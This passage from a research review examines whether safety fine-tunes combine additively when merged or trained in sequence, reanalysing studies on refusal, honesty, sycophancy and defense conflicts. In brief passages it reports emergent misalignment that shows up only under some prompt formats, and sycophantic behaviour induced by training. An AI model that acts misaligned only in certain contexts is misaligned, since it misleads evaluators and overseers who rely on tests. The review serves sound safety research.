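| No template | +6.9 points | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Alpaca, used in training | +0.3 points | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| ChatML, not used in training | +12.5 points | 7.7 to 20.9 |

With the Alpaca template, the contrast fell to a twentieth of its original size. The 90% intervals, overall and for each seed, lay within ±2 points, which is evidence that any remaining contrast was small, not just that the test failed to detect one. The contrast remained large with ChatML, although Zhu and colleagues had expected that template to have the same effect. They conclude that testing in the training template can hide interference that remains on other prompts.

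The template may have hidden the interaction rather than removed it. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a follow-up study, traced the ratio's collapse to a denominator about 13 times as large, with no reduction in the interaction itself. The template made the fine-tunes change the next token much more, so an interaction of similar size became a much smaller share of the total change. This effect isn't general, because the same template raised the ratio when the follow-up merged six vectors instead of two.

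In a safety test, a prompt that resembles the training data can also have the opposite effect and expose a problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary chat mixed with 20% insecure code. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the coding data. A merge that passes in one format may fail in another, and neither study provides a way to predict which format will show the problem.

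### Random vectors and repeated training runs

An interaction ratio of 8.5% is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as large. Zhu and colleagues therefore paired their code vectors with two other kinds of vector, again on the 1.5B model:

| Code vector merged with | Ratio on code prompts |
|---|---|
| A random vector of the same length | about 0.4% |
| A math vector | 2.5% |
| A safety vector | 8.5% |
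| A code vector from another seed | 9.3% |

The random vectors combined almost perfectly additively, with ratios between 0.1% and 0.5% on all four types of prompt. Moving the weights by a given distance therefore does not by itself create much non-additivity.

Hidekel and Raviv also found, in image models, that the direction of a change in the weights mattered far more than its size. They used slopes taken at the fine-tuned model to forecast how a second task vector would change the model's logits. The forecast failed when they took the slopes at the pretrained base instead. When they took them at a random point as far from the fine-tuned model as the base is, the forecast's cosine similarity to the real change fell only from 0.949 to 0.945.

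The two code vectors were the least additive of the four pairs, although Zhu and colleagues had expected them to combine almost additively. Adding them is close to a sham combination, in which a vector is added to itself, so the ratio reflects both the curvature of a single behavior's coefficient curve and any interaction between the two runs.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ratio rises with how closely two tasks are related. The ordering in the table fits this only if code is more closely related to safety training than to math, which is not obvious. Summarization+translation reached 9.4% on code prompts, so the same-task result is not an upper limit.

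### Why the prediction fails for TIES

The additive prediction is a fair baseline only when the merging method adds the task vectors. TIES averages the entries that agree in sign, so even if the network were perfectly linear, its results would differ from the additive prediction.

When Zhu and colleagues merged the same vectors with TIES instead of addition, the measured departure from the prediction was 1.4 to 7 times as large. The increase was greatest where the fine-tunes had changed the output least. All three of their predictions for TIES failed, and the contrast no longer followed the pattern across prompts that it had shown with addition. Most of the increase could come from using the wrong total amount of each vector in the prediction, so the larger values don't show that TIES causes more interference between behaviors.

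### From the next token to safety behavior

Most of these results concern only the first token, and some change when whole answers are measured. Zhu and colleagues also calculated the contrast over full reference answers, giving the models the correct text up to each point and comparing their probabilities for the next token. On public code prompts, the contrast was +3.7 points, about half its first-token value. On public math prompts, the first-token contrast had been within the margin of zero, but the full-answer contrast was +1.9, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.9. The merges that looked equally additive at the first token of math answers therefore differed slightly later in the answers.

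Running the models' code did not show clearly which pair had the larger interaction. Zhu and colleagues counted the problems each model solved on its first attempt in HumanEval+ (164 problems) and MBPP+ (378). They calculated the signed interaction in pass rates, AB − A − B + base, but compared only its absolute size between the two pairs. The interaction was larger for code+safety by 4.1 points on HumanEval+ (interval −2.4 to 12.6), and the difference on MBPP+ was −0.1 points (−2.7 to 2.4). Both results are compatible with no difference, but the HumanEval+ result is also compatible with a large one. Because the comparison used absolute values, it does not show whether the merges solved more or fewer problems than additivity predicts.

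The study provides even less evidence about safety behavior. Its safety vector came from fine-tuning on safety data, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models refused harmful requests or over-refused harmless ones. None of the pairs combined two safety behaviors, such as refusal and honesty. Half of their public safety prompts were unsafe requests and half were safe ones, so a merge that refused more of both than predicted could get the same ratio as one that refused fewer of both.

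The next token can still be informative about refusal if the measure focuses on tokens that typically open refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals to open-ended questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and almost none of its other answers. The same was true of "I" and "As" for Qwen3-8B. A tester could calculate the log-odds of such an opening for the four models and apply AB − A − B + base. A positive result would mean more refusal than predicted, which is synergy on harmful prompts and a greater tendency to over-refuse on harmless ones. The JSD covers the whole vocabulary, so it would count a switch from "I" to "Sorry" as a change even if both began a refusal.

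The tester would still have to compare the openings with full answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores on multiple-choice questions often did not match the answers instruction-tuned models then wrote, and it advised particular caution on sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. The scores also changed more with prompt format than the written answers did.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses a signed measure, which can show whether a merge's effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects but can also mislead. Nadaf added together the weight changes from four fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and measured the increase in the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Separately, the fine-tunes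 raised it by between 109 and 123 units, for a sum of 472, but the merge raised it by only 116. The harmful effects were therefore far less than additive, which the interaction ratio could not have shown.

Much of that shortfall comes from a ceiling in the measure. Each fine-tuned model already came close to the highest score any model reached, and training on four times as much data changed its score by at most about 5 units. Whether the merge scored above or below one model trained on all four datasets together also depended on which answers Nadaf counted. The merge scored 12.6 units lower on misaligned answers, but 9.2 units higher when Nadaf subtracted the change in log-probability for well-behaved answers.

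## What do published merges of safety fine-tunes show?

Few researchers have merged two safety fine-tunes and scored the result on both behaviors. Choudhary and colleagues come closest to the four-model design, with scores for the base, each fine-tune and the merge. Their scores don't establish whether the behaviors combine additively, because the merges contain half of each task vector while the separate fine-tunes were scored only at full strength. This mismatch undermines both the apparent strong non-additivity on some measures and the apparent perfect additivity on another.

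### Refusal training merged with harm classification

Choudhary and colleagues made two full fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. They trained the sorting fine-tune on CARES, a set of medical prompts graded from 0 to 3 for harm, and the refusal fine-tune on WildJailbreak. They then merged the two with four operators at a coefficient of 0.5 each.

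| Model | Prompts sorted correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Sorting fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges kept most of the refusal training and lost most of the sorting ability. The accuracy scores don't establish Choudhary and colleagues' conclusion that refusal overwrote the model's recognition of harm. The base model scored 0.3%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four equally common grades, so it probably wasn't giving grades in a form the scorer could read. The merges may have had the same problem, or may have refused to grade the prompts, while still being able to tell mild harm from severe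 harm. Counting how often each model gave any grade would help settle this.

The sorting fine-tune's 0.8% refusal rate is also ambiguous. A model trained to answer with a harm grade may grade an attack instead of refusing it. That gives the attacker nothing useful, but the test would still record a failure because it counts refusals. The same behavior would explain why the test counted every harmless prompt as answered.

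### Direction, length and the matched rerun

The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. Ilharco and colleagues had suggested that near-right angles are why adding task vectors works well, but Nadaf points out that they were speculating and never tested this as a condition for additivity. Merged pairs of Ilharco and colleagues' image classifiers kept 98.9% of the separate models' performance, while the linear average here kept about a sixth of the sorting accuracy. A low cosine shows only that the vectors change the weights in unrelated directions, and those changes can still interact.

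Choudhary and colleagues attribute this result to the vectors' lengths. In each layer, the refusal vector's length was between 0.84 and 1.41 and the sorting vector's was between 0.20 and 0.35. This is a good explanation for the result with TIES, which favors large entries when it trims each vector and picks signs. Where the two vectors had opposite signs, TIES picked the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

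Vector length is a weaker explanation for the linear average's result, because that average contains exactly half of the sorting vector however long the refusal vector is. Length could still matter if the larger change disrupts how the network uses the smaller one.

Choudhary and colleagues repeated the merges with the refusal model retrained on about 9,000 examples, to match the sorting data:

| Model in the matched run | Prompts sorted correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
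|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Linear average | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

Choudhary and colleagues read this as causal support for the length explanation, with the caveat that the new refusal model was also weaker. Only the DARE-TIES result clearly fits that reading. Its sorting accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0%, but it lost nearly all of the refusal training, scoring within a point of the base model on both refusal measures. Sorting accuracy fell slightly under linear averaging. The share of very large entries in the refusal vector dropped about fortyfold, but the paper doesn't give the new vector's length, so it is unclear how much of the gap remained.

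They also searched for the attention heads that each model needs. In the full-data linear average, 43% of the heads that only the sorting model needed were still necessary, compared with 82% of those that only the refusal model needed. This difference largely disappeared in the matched run, but the merge still sorted only 10.5% of prompts correctly, so losing more sorting heads than refusal heads can't fully explain the poor sorting.

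A norm-matched merge of the original fine-tunes would be a more direct test, but Choudhary and colleagues leave it to future work. *EnchTable* (2025) uses a similar step when merging a safety vector with the vector for a non-safety task. It scales the safety vector to a length comparable to the other vector's before merging, and reports that this helps preserve performance on the non-safety task.

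### Four null models applied to the same merge

The predictions below come from applying the null models to refusal rates published by Choudhary and colleagues, who do not calculate interactions themselves. The table also includes the midpoint of the two parents' refusal rates, which is the no-blending prediction for an average in a mixture experiment. A positive difference means the linear average refused more attacks than predicted.

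| Null model | Matched run: prediction | Merge (58.8%) minus prediction | Full data: prediction | Merge (81.1%) minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' midpoint | 38.9% | +19.9 points | 44.4% | +36.7 points |
| Response additivity | 49.1% | +9.7 points | 60.1% | +21.0 points |
| Bliss independence | 68.0% | −9.2 points | 83.3% | −2.2 points |
| Highest single agent | 77.0% | −18.2 points | 88.0% | −6.9 points |

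In both runs, the merge is synergistic under response additivity but antagonistic under Bliss independence and highest single agent. The same four scores can therefore be reported as either synergy or antagonism, depending on the criterion chosen.

The Bliss prediction is especially sensitive to whether it is calculated from failures or refusals, because the two fine-tunes push refusals in opposite directions. The table's prediction uses failures, meaning attacks that the model did not refuse. In the matched run, that gives 99.2% × 23.0% / 71.3% = 32.0% failures, or 68.0% refusals. Applying the same rule to refusals gives 0.8% × 77.0% / 28.7% = 2.1%. The merged model refused 58.8% of attacks, which is 9 points of antagonism under the first calculation but 57 points of synergy under the second. Loewe additivity doesn't help either, because the sorting vector lowers refusals and there may be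 no coefficient at which it alone would produce a 58.8% refusal rate.

The other two measures give very different results under response additivity:

| Measure | Run | Prediction | Linear average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts answered | Full data | 80.9% | 81.0% | +0.1 points |
| Harmless prompts answered | Matched | 76.2% | 81.9% | +5.7 points |
| Prompts sorted correctly | Full data | 77.5% | 12.7% | −64.8 points |
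| Prompts sorted correctly | Matched | 77.1% | 10.5% | −66.6 points |

The almost perfect agreement on harmless prompts in the full-data run doesn't recur in the matched run, but the loss of sorting accuracy does. The refusal vector alone raised accuracy by half a point over the base, but it appears to lower accuracy by 64 points when combined with the sorting vector. If properly matched controls showed the same reversal, no change of measurement scale could remove the interaction.

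### Why these scores can't test for an interaction

The predictions above use full-strength fine-tunes because Choudhary and colleagues report no half-strength controls. The published scores put little limit on what those controls would show, so the same merge could be synergistic, additive or antagonistic. For refusals in the matched run, these are three constructed possibilities:

| Half-strength sorting control | Half-strength refusal control | Response additivity predicts | Interaction in the 58.8% merge |
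|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 36.3% | +22.5 points, synergy |
| 17.5% | 70% | 58.8% | 0 |
| 25% | 75% | 71.3% | −12.5 points, antagonism |

Experiments that halve a vector need new controls, because half a vector may not have half the effect. Hu and colleagues found that half of Gemma-3-12B's instruction-tuning vector produced almost none of the full vector's effect on toxicity scores. In the same experiments, scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly the same at every coefficient, so how one safety measure changes with the coefficient is a poor guide to how another does.

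The assumption that every effect halves exactly would also undo the study's best evidence for additivity. Under that assumption, response additivity predicts the midpoint of the parents' rates. In the full-data run, that midpoint was 86.9% of harmless prompts answered, but the merge answered 81.0%, so the apparent match would become 5.9 points of extra over-refusal.

The midpoint comparison is a valid test of how an average compares with its full-strength parents. The linear average scored much closer to the refusal fine-tune than to the other parent on attacks and on sorting. But this could happen without any interaction between the fine-tunes if their effects vary nonlinearly with their merge coefficients.

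Choudhary and colleagues could add the missing controls without further training by building two more models for each run from the weights they already have. They also don't report the number of test prompts or repeat the fine-tunes with other seeds, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for any of these differences.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues studied behaviors closer to the refusal and honesty that many developers would want to merge. They made five fine-tunes each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. Three of the five each used data labeled for one trait, either helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The other two used data labeled for helpfulness together with either honesty or harmlessness. Every merge combined all five fine-tunes of one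 model.

The honesty score is the share of answers on HaluEval-Wild that GPT-4 judged free of invented facts. SaladBench measures how often a model responds safely to harmful prompts, and OR-Bench measures how often it answers harmless prompts that look harmful. Higher scores are better on all three. The means below are calculated from the published scores.

| Test and base model | Base | Honesty fine-tune | Harmlessness fine-tune | Best of five | Mean of five | Weight average |
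|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, Llama | 53.5 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 56.0 | 54.7 | 57.8 |
| Honesty, Mistral | 62.2 | 65.2 | 59.0 | 65.2 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| SaladBench, Llama | 91.2 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| SaladBench, Mistral | 78.1 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| OR-Bench, Llama | 27.0 | 22.0 | 27.9 | 58.9 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| OR-Bench, Mistral | 74.7 | 60.8 | 69.5 | 86.1 | 74.9 | 72.9 |

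On Llama, the weight average was more honest than any of the five fine-tunes, which is synergy under the highest-single-agent criterion. Its lead over the best fine-tune was only 1.8 points, or about nine answers on HaluEval-Wild's 500 prompts. If each model answered each prompt once, an unpaired 95% interval for that difference would be about ±6 points.

Yang and colleagues built a second set of Llama merges to compare merging with training in stages. In that set, the weight average scored 53.2 on honesty, slightly below the base model. In the main experiment, scores on the same test ranged from 53.0 to 59.3 depending on which of the thirteen merging methods was used.

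On Mistral, all thirteen merges were less honest than the base model. This loss could come entirely from the fine-tunes rather than from antagonism between them. Four of the five fine-tunes were also less honest than the base, one of them scoring only 50.6, and the weight average scored 1.3 points above the mean of its parents. A developer would still have good reason to reject the merge.

The weight average beat the mean of its parents in five of the six rows. Diminishing returns could explain this. An equal average of five fine-tunes contains a fifth of each vector, and each may have more than a fifth of its full effect at that strength. Testing response additivity would require scores for every vector at a coefficient of 0.2. Predicting from the full-strength scores instead would give 48.1 for Mistral's honesty, and the weight average would appear to have 12.5 points of synergy.

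Even with the right controls, an interaction in a five-way merge could come from any of the ten pairs of fine-tunes or from a larger combination. Yang and colleagues report no merges of just two fine-tunes, so their results can't isolate the interaction between honesty and harmlessness. Two of the fine-tunes also used training data with mixed labels, so the behaviors weren't clearly separate even before merging.

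They do conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. The claim describes a side effect of each fine-tune alone, so an additive prediction for a merge would already include it. On Llama, the evidence that harmlessness training weakens honesty is also very weak, since it lowered the honesty score by 0.17 points, or less than one prompt in 500.

Honesty training made both models safer on harmful prompts. Their average harmlessness scores fell only because the average includes OR-Bench, where the share of harmless prompts answered dropped by 5 points for Llama and 14 for Mistral. Honesty training therefore made these models more likely to refuse in general, so merging it with refusal training could worsen over-refusal even if the effects simply add.

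### When a merge is safer than both parents

Most research on merging and safety is about whether one parent's safety survives. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can produce an unsafe model, as Choudhary and colleagues recount. This result doesn't require an interaction, because an additive null model also predicts a less safe merge if one task vector makes the model less safe on its own.

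*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between making a model safer and avoiding over-refusal.

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an operator designed to protect safety when developers merge a chat model with a math or code model. For each fine-tune, the operator estimates each weight's importance in both the base and the fine-tuned model by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss on examples of that task. It keeps the task-vector entries for weights that rank highly in both models, drops any entry selected for more than one task, and adds the rest to the base model.

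The table gives failure rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Merge | Chat model | Math or code model | LED-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with code | 21.50% | 61.25% | 14.75% |
| Llama-3-8B with math | 21.50% | 42.00% | 21.00% |
| Mistral-7B with math | 54.75% | 46.00% | 16.00% |
| Llama-2-13B with math | 28.25% | 45.75% | 13.75% |
| Llama-2-13B with code | 28.25% | 15.50% | 14.75% |

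Every merge failed less often than either parent, which counts as synergy under the highest-single-agent model, but two of the margins are less than a percentage point. On a second test, SORRY-Bench, the Llama-2 code merge did worse than its code parent, failing on 15.1% of prompts compared with 12.4%. The Mistral merge had a much larger margin and failed less often than either parent on both tests.

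Ma, Liu and colleagues don't report HarmBench scores for the pretrained base models, so the failure rates expected under response additivity can't be calculated. For the Llama-3 code merge, the expected rate is 82.75% minus the base failure rate. The merge is synergistic if the base fails on less than 68% of prompts and antagonistic if it fails on more. The Mistral merge is synergistic under Bliss independence whatever the base score. Its expected failure rate is 25.2% (54.75% × 46.00%) divided by the base failure rate, which is at least 25.2%, and the merge failed on 16.0% of prompts.

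That would be the strongest sign of synergy in these studies if the parents were suitable controls, but each parent contains its full task vector, while the merge contains only selected entries from each. Selection alone might have made the chat model safer, or removed whatever made the math model unsafe. Adding each vector's selected entries to the base model separately and scoring the two resulting models would test both possibilities.

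There is some reason to suspect an effect of this kind. When Ma, Liu and colleagues varied how much of each vector the Mistral merge kept, its lowest failure rate, 7.75%, came from keeping only a tenth of the weights selected for safety. If the merge's safety came mainly from the chat model's vector, keeping so little of it should have made the merge less safe. They also chose the operator's settings by grid search, which tends to favor unusually good results.

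A low failure rate can also mean that a model no longer understands requests. When Ma, Liu and colleagues used other operators, some merges repeated the prompt template or gave confused answers, and the researchers excluded those safety scores. Their own merges still solved math and code problems, so they weren't broken to that extent. But the evaluation didn't test for over-refusal, so a merge that refused many harmless requests would have looked just as safe.

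### Does reducing sycophancy strengthen refusal?

One safety behavior might support another. For example, reducing sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too easily, might strengthen refusal, since a model less inclined to please users might refuse more readily. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this idea in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* through training, without merging any models.

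One study fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on a mix of sycophantic answers and ordinary instructions. In some runs, it added an internal activation associated with sycophancy during training and removed it afterward. The added activation already pushed the model toward sycophantic answers, so the weights learned less sycophancy than in the runs without it. The study compares the models from these two kinds of runs.

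In the largest model, the method lowered the sycophancy rate by 53.5 percentage points on 400 prompts but raised refusals by only 1.7 points, or five of 296 harmful requests. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusals by 7.1. Refusals also fell slightly in the middle-sized model. Adding random activations sometimes raised refusals as much as adding the sycophancy activation did, so the small gain in the largest model may have had little to do with sycophancy.

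The result was different when users pressed for an answer. Wang and colleagues added two or three sentences to each harmful request, for example saying that a refusal would feel like a betrayal. Ordinary sycophancy training lowered refusals by 7.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model. Versions trained with the added activation refused 14.5 to 26.4 points more often than the ordinary ones. These versions mostly used stronger activations than the models in the direct test, so the results aren't fully comparable. But for the largest model, the gain under pressure was 4.9 times the gain on direct requests at the same training strength.

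This is again a side effect of one kind of training on another behavior, so it can't show how two task vectors interact, but it does suggest a useful experiment. If an anti-sycophancy vector has no effect on direct refusals, then response additivity, Bliss independence and highest single agent all predict that adding it to a refusal vector will leave the refusal rate unchanged. Any clear difference would then be an interaction under all three null models. The null models would make different predictions for requests with added pressure, where both vectors might help, so a tester should score the two kinds of request separately.

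### What each study can test

None of these studies merged debiasing with another safety behavior. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting a bias vector aggressively often harms fluency and task performance, while gentler merging may leave too much bias. An interaction test would need separate controls for this damage to fluency and performance.

| Study | What it combined | Comparisons its scores allow | Missing controls |
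|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | Refusal and harm sorting | Merge against the better parent and the parents' midpoint; no valid test of response additivity or Bliss independence | Both vectors at half strength; a norm-matched merge; the separate parts of the TIES merges; repeated training runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Five fine-tunes for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | Merge against the best parent and the parents' mean | Each vector at the merge's coefficient; merges of two fine-tunes; repeated training runs |
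| Ma, Liu and colleagues | A chat model with math or code models | Highest single agent, using the full parents; a limit on the Bliss prediction for Mistral | The pretrained base; the selected part of each vector alone; a test of over-refusal |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing; one training method at several strengths | None; it measures the side effect of less sycophancy on refusal | A refusal fine-tune with and without an anti-sycophancy vector |

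## Does applying safety training in sequence give the same answer as merging?

Sequential safety training does not generally give the same answer as merging. Adding two task vectors to a base model gives the same weights in either order, whereas a second round of training starts from a model that the first round has already changed. Studies of sequential training are still useful because several report all four scores needed to test for an interaction. However, they measure the interaction between two rounds of training, so they provide only indirect evidence about merging.

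### Why order matters in training

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. A step of training A moves the weight halfway from its current value to 4, and a step of training B moves it halfway to 2. One step of A alone gives 2 and one step of B alone gives 1, so the task vectors are +2 and +1. Merging adds them to the starting weight, which gives 3. Training on A and then B gives 2, because the step of A has already moved the weight to B's target. Training on B and then A gives 2.5.

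For one small step of gradient descent on each task, Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves a rule that amounts to this:

A then B ≈ merge + η²·(H_B g_A)

B then A ≈ merge + η²·(H_A g_B)

Here η is the learning rate, g_A and g_B are the slopes of the two training losses at the base model, and H_A and H_B are the second derivatives of those losses. In the example, the corrections are −1 and −0.5.

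The results of the two orders differ by the difference between these corrections, so they can be identical even when both are far from the merge. If A and B both pull the weight toward 4, either order gives 3 but the merge gives 4. An order that doesn't matter therefore isn't evidence that a merge would behave like the sequence, or that the two behaviors are additive.

*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) measured the order gap in nine language models. The measured gap matched the formula almost exactly when both were calculated from the same training examples. The step size at which order began to matter varied by a factor of about 1,000 across models and pairs of tasks. For more than a third of these combinations, order began to matter at step sizes where the effect of a single update was still predictable.

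*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact only for one small step, but real fine-tuning takes many. Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of instruction training would give the lower loss on a target task. The predictions were right 98.1% of the time after one step on each dataset and 73.1% after twenty, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Two measures of composability

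Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, built an early framework for studying such sequences. They tested 417 combinations of knowledge editing (changing particular facts), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) and compression, mostly on Llama-3-8B. For two interventions at fixed settings and a score from 0 to 1, their two measures are:

order-free error = 1 − the score in the better order

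order sensitivity = the absolute difference between the scores in the two orders

Combining LoRA editing with an unlearning method called gradient ascent gave the edits an order-free error of 0.00 and an order sensitivity of 1.0, meaning that they worked perfectly in one order and not at all in the other. With another unlearning method, RMU, both measures were 0.00. The paper's printed formula for order-free error takes the worse order, but its description and results fit the better one.

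Order-free error measures how good the result is, and order sensitivity compares two sequences. Neither metric uses a null model, so neither measures an interaction. Both depend heavily on which test is used. For example, combining the editor MEMIT with the compression method Wanda gave an order sensitivity of 0.00 on MMLU but 0.24 on whether the edits worked.

### ConflictEval

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, studied sequences made up entirely of safety, privacy and fairness training. Their framework, ConflictEval, covers six defenses:

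| Risk | Defenses | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | DPO, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers; CAT, which trains against small disturbances to the model's input | Share of 404 harmful prompts that get a harmful answer |
| Privacy | NPO, which makes memorized answers less likely; RMU, which scrambles the activations linked to them | How much of a memorized answer the model can still predict |
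| Fairness | Unbias, which unlearns stereotypes; TV, which subtracts the task vector of a model trained to be more biased | Distance from an even preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences |

The experiments used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. Every model first learned facts about fictitious authors, so that the privacy defenses had something to remove. Each of the six defenses can come before any of the four that target a different risk from its own, which makes 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in all.

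The relative regression rate measures how much of the first defense's benefit the second one reverses:

regression rate = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (base risk − risk after the first)

On the smaller Llama model, DPO lowered the share of harmful answers from 65.35% to 46.70%, and NPO then raised it to 50.95%. The rate is 4.25/18.65 = 0.228, so NPO undid about 23% of DPO's benefit. A rate of 1 means the risk has returned to its starting level, and a negative rate means the second defense reduced the first risk further.

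Meng and colleagues count a conflict when the second defense lowers the risk it targets but the risk targeted by the first defense rises. They found conflicts in 57 of the 144 sequences: 30 of the 48 that began with a fairness defense, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety defense and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defense.

The same sequence sometimes had opposite effects on different models. Adding NPO after DPO gave a regression rate of 0.697 on the smaller Gemma model and −0.314 on the larger one. The order also mattered, since on the smaller Llama model RMU after DPO reversed 31% of the safety gain, whereas DPO after RMU slightly improved privacy. In some sequences, the second defense reduced the first risk more than the first defense had. On the larger Qwen model, DPO lowered harmful answers from 68.1% to 55.3%, and subtracting the bias vector then lowered them to 18.7%, a regression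 rate of −2.864.

The counts come from single training runs, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show how often a given pair would conflict if trained again. The definition of a conflict also sets no minimum size, so it includes a rise in harmful answers from 0.58% to 0.74%, a difference of less than one prompt in 404.

### A conflict is not the same as antagonism

The regression rate does not measure the effect of the second defense alone. An additive prediction already includes any harm from that defense, so testing for an interaction also requires measuring the first risk after applying only the second defense.

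The appendix to *Defenses at Odds* supplies it. When the same two defenses appear in the opposite order, the tables give both risks after what is now the first defense. This completes the four scores for every sequence. The table applies response additivity to four sequences, with harmful answers as the failure rate:

| Sequence and model | Base | First alone | Second alone | Predicted | Both | Regression rate | Interaction |
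|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO then NPO, smaller Gemma | 56.9% | 40.5% | 80.8% | 64.4% | 51.9% | 0.697 | −12.5 points |
| DPO then NPO, larger Gemma | 65.9% | 26.7% | 52.2% | 13.0% | 14.4% | −0.314 | +1.5 points |
| DPO then NPO, smaller Llama | 65.4% | 46.7% | 54.2% | 35.6% | 51.0% | 0.228 | +15.4 points |
| CAT then TV, larger Qwen | 68.1% | 0.6% | 47.6% | −19.9% | 28.7% | 0.417 | +48.6 points |

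The top row shows one of the strongest conflicts in the study, yet it counts as synergistic under response additivity. NPO alone made the smaller Gemma model much less safe, but it did less damage when applied after DPO. On the larger Gemma model, NPO strengthened the earlier protection, but by slightly less than response additivity predicts.

Across all 48 sequences that began with a safety defense, the same calculation gives:

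| | Antagonistic | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 10 | 8 |
| No conflict | 8 | 22 |

The number of conflicts is therefore a poor measure of how many interactions are antagonistic. Many of these interactions are also too small to distinguish from noise, since only 15 of the 48 exceed 10 points, roughly the margin of error for a test of this size.

The Qwen result in the bottom row is too large for sampling noise to explain, and no change of scale would remove it. Subtracting the bias vector lowered the rate of harmful answers by 20 points on its own but raised it by 28 points after CAT, which is a strongly antagonistic interaction. Applying the same two defenses in the reverse order gave a final rate of 0.0%.

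The most consistent pattern was conflict when CAT followed a fairness defense. This happened in all 12 such sequences, with CAT reversing between 19% and 72% of the debiasing. CAT alone changed the fairness score by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these losses are also antagonistic under response additivity. In all 12 cases, the final model was less biased when debiasing came last. The later training seems to have partly overwritten the earlier debiasing, which can't happen in the same way in a merge because a merge has no later training.

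### From sequences to merges

ConflictEval has no merged models, but most of the work needed to add them is done. The six defenses form 12 pairs in which the two defenses have different targets, so 72 merges would cover all six base models. Each merge requires only the base model and two single-defense models that Meng and colleagues have already trained, and those two models also serve as its controls. Comparing each merge with the models trained on the same two defenses in sequence, in both orders, would show directly how well one method's results predict the other's.

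A second comparison would show why they differ. The weights of a sequentially trained model are exactly

base + (first update) + (second update)

The second update is the change in weights during the second round of training. Adding it to the base model alone would give the missing single-vector control. Comparing the four models would then measure only how the two updates interact inside the network, without the effect of the first defense on what the second one learned. The comparison would also need repeated training runs and a test on harmless prompts.

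Some of the sequences may already be merges. TV subtracts a task vector, so if Meng and colleagues used the same bias vector for every starting model, training with DPO or CAT and then applying TV is the same as combining two fixed vectors. The paper doesn't specify whether they did. If so, merging DPO with debiasing was synergistic on five of the six models, while merging CAT with debiasing was antagonistic on four. The choice of safety training would then matter as much as the choice of behavior. Response additivity and Bliss independence give the same direction of interaction in all 12 cases.

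### The activation experiments and the repair

Meng and colleagues suspected that a conflict occurs when the second defense pushes the model's internal activations back against a change that the first defense relied on. They tested this on 11 selected sequences:

1. For each risk, they found a direction in each layer by subtracting the average activation on one type of example from the average on its opposite, such as harmless requests from harmful ones.
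2. They undid the first defense's change along that direction in one layer at a time. If a measure of the risk then rose, they counted that layer as supporting the defense.
3. They measured whether the second defense moved the activations further along the same direction or back.

The second defense moved the activations back in all eight sequences where the earlier protection weakened, and further forward in the other three. But the size of the movement did not predict the size of the loss well. On the smaller Gemma model, a backward movement of 0.050 accompanied a regression rate of 0.697, while on the larger Qwen model a movement of 1.322 accompanied a rate of 0.045. These eleven sequences were chosen from 144, so they can show that this mechanism is plausible but not how common it is.

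Their repair, Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention, adds a penalty during the second round of training whenever the activations move back along a supporting direction. Movement in other directions costs nothing. They tried it on six conflicts:

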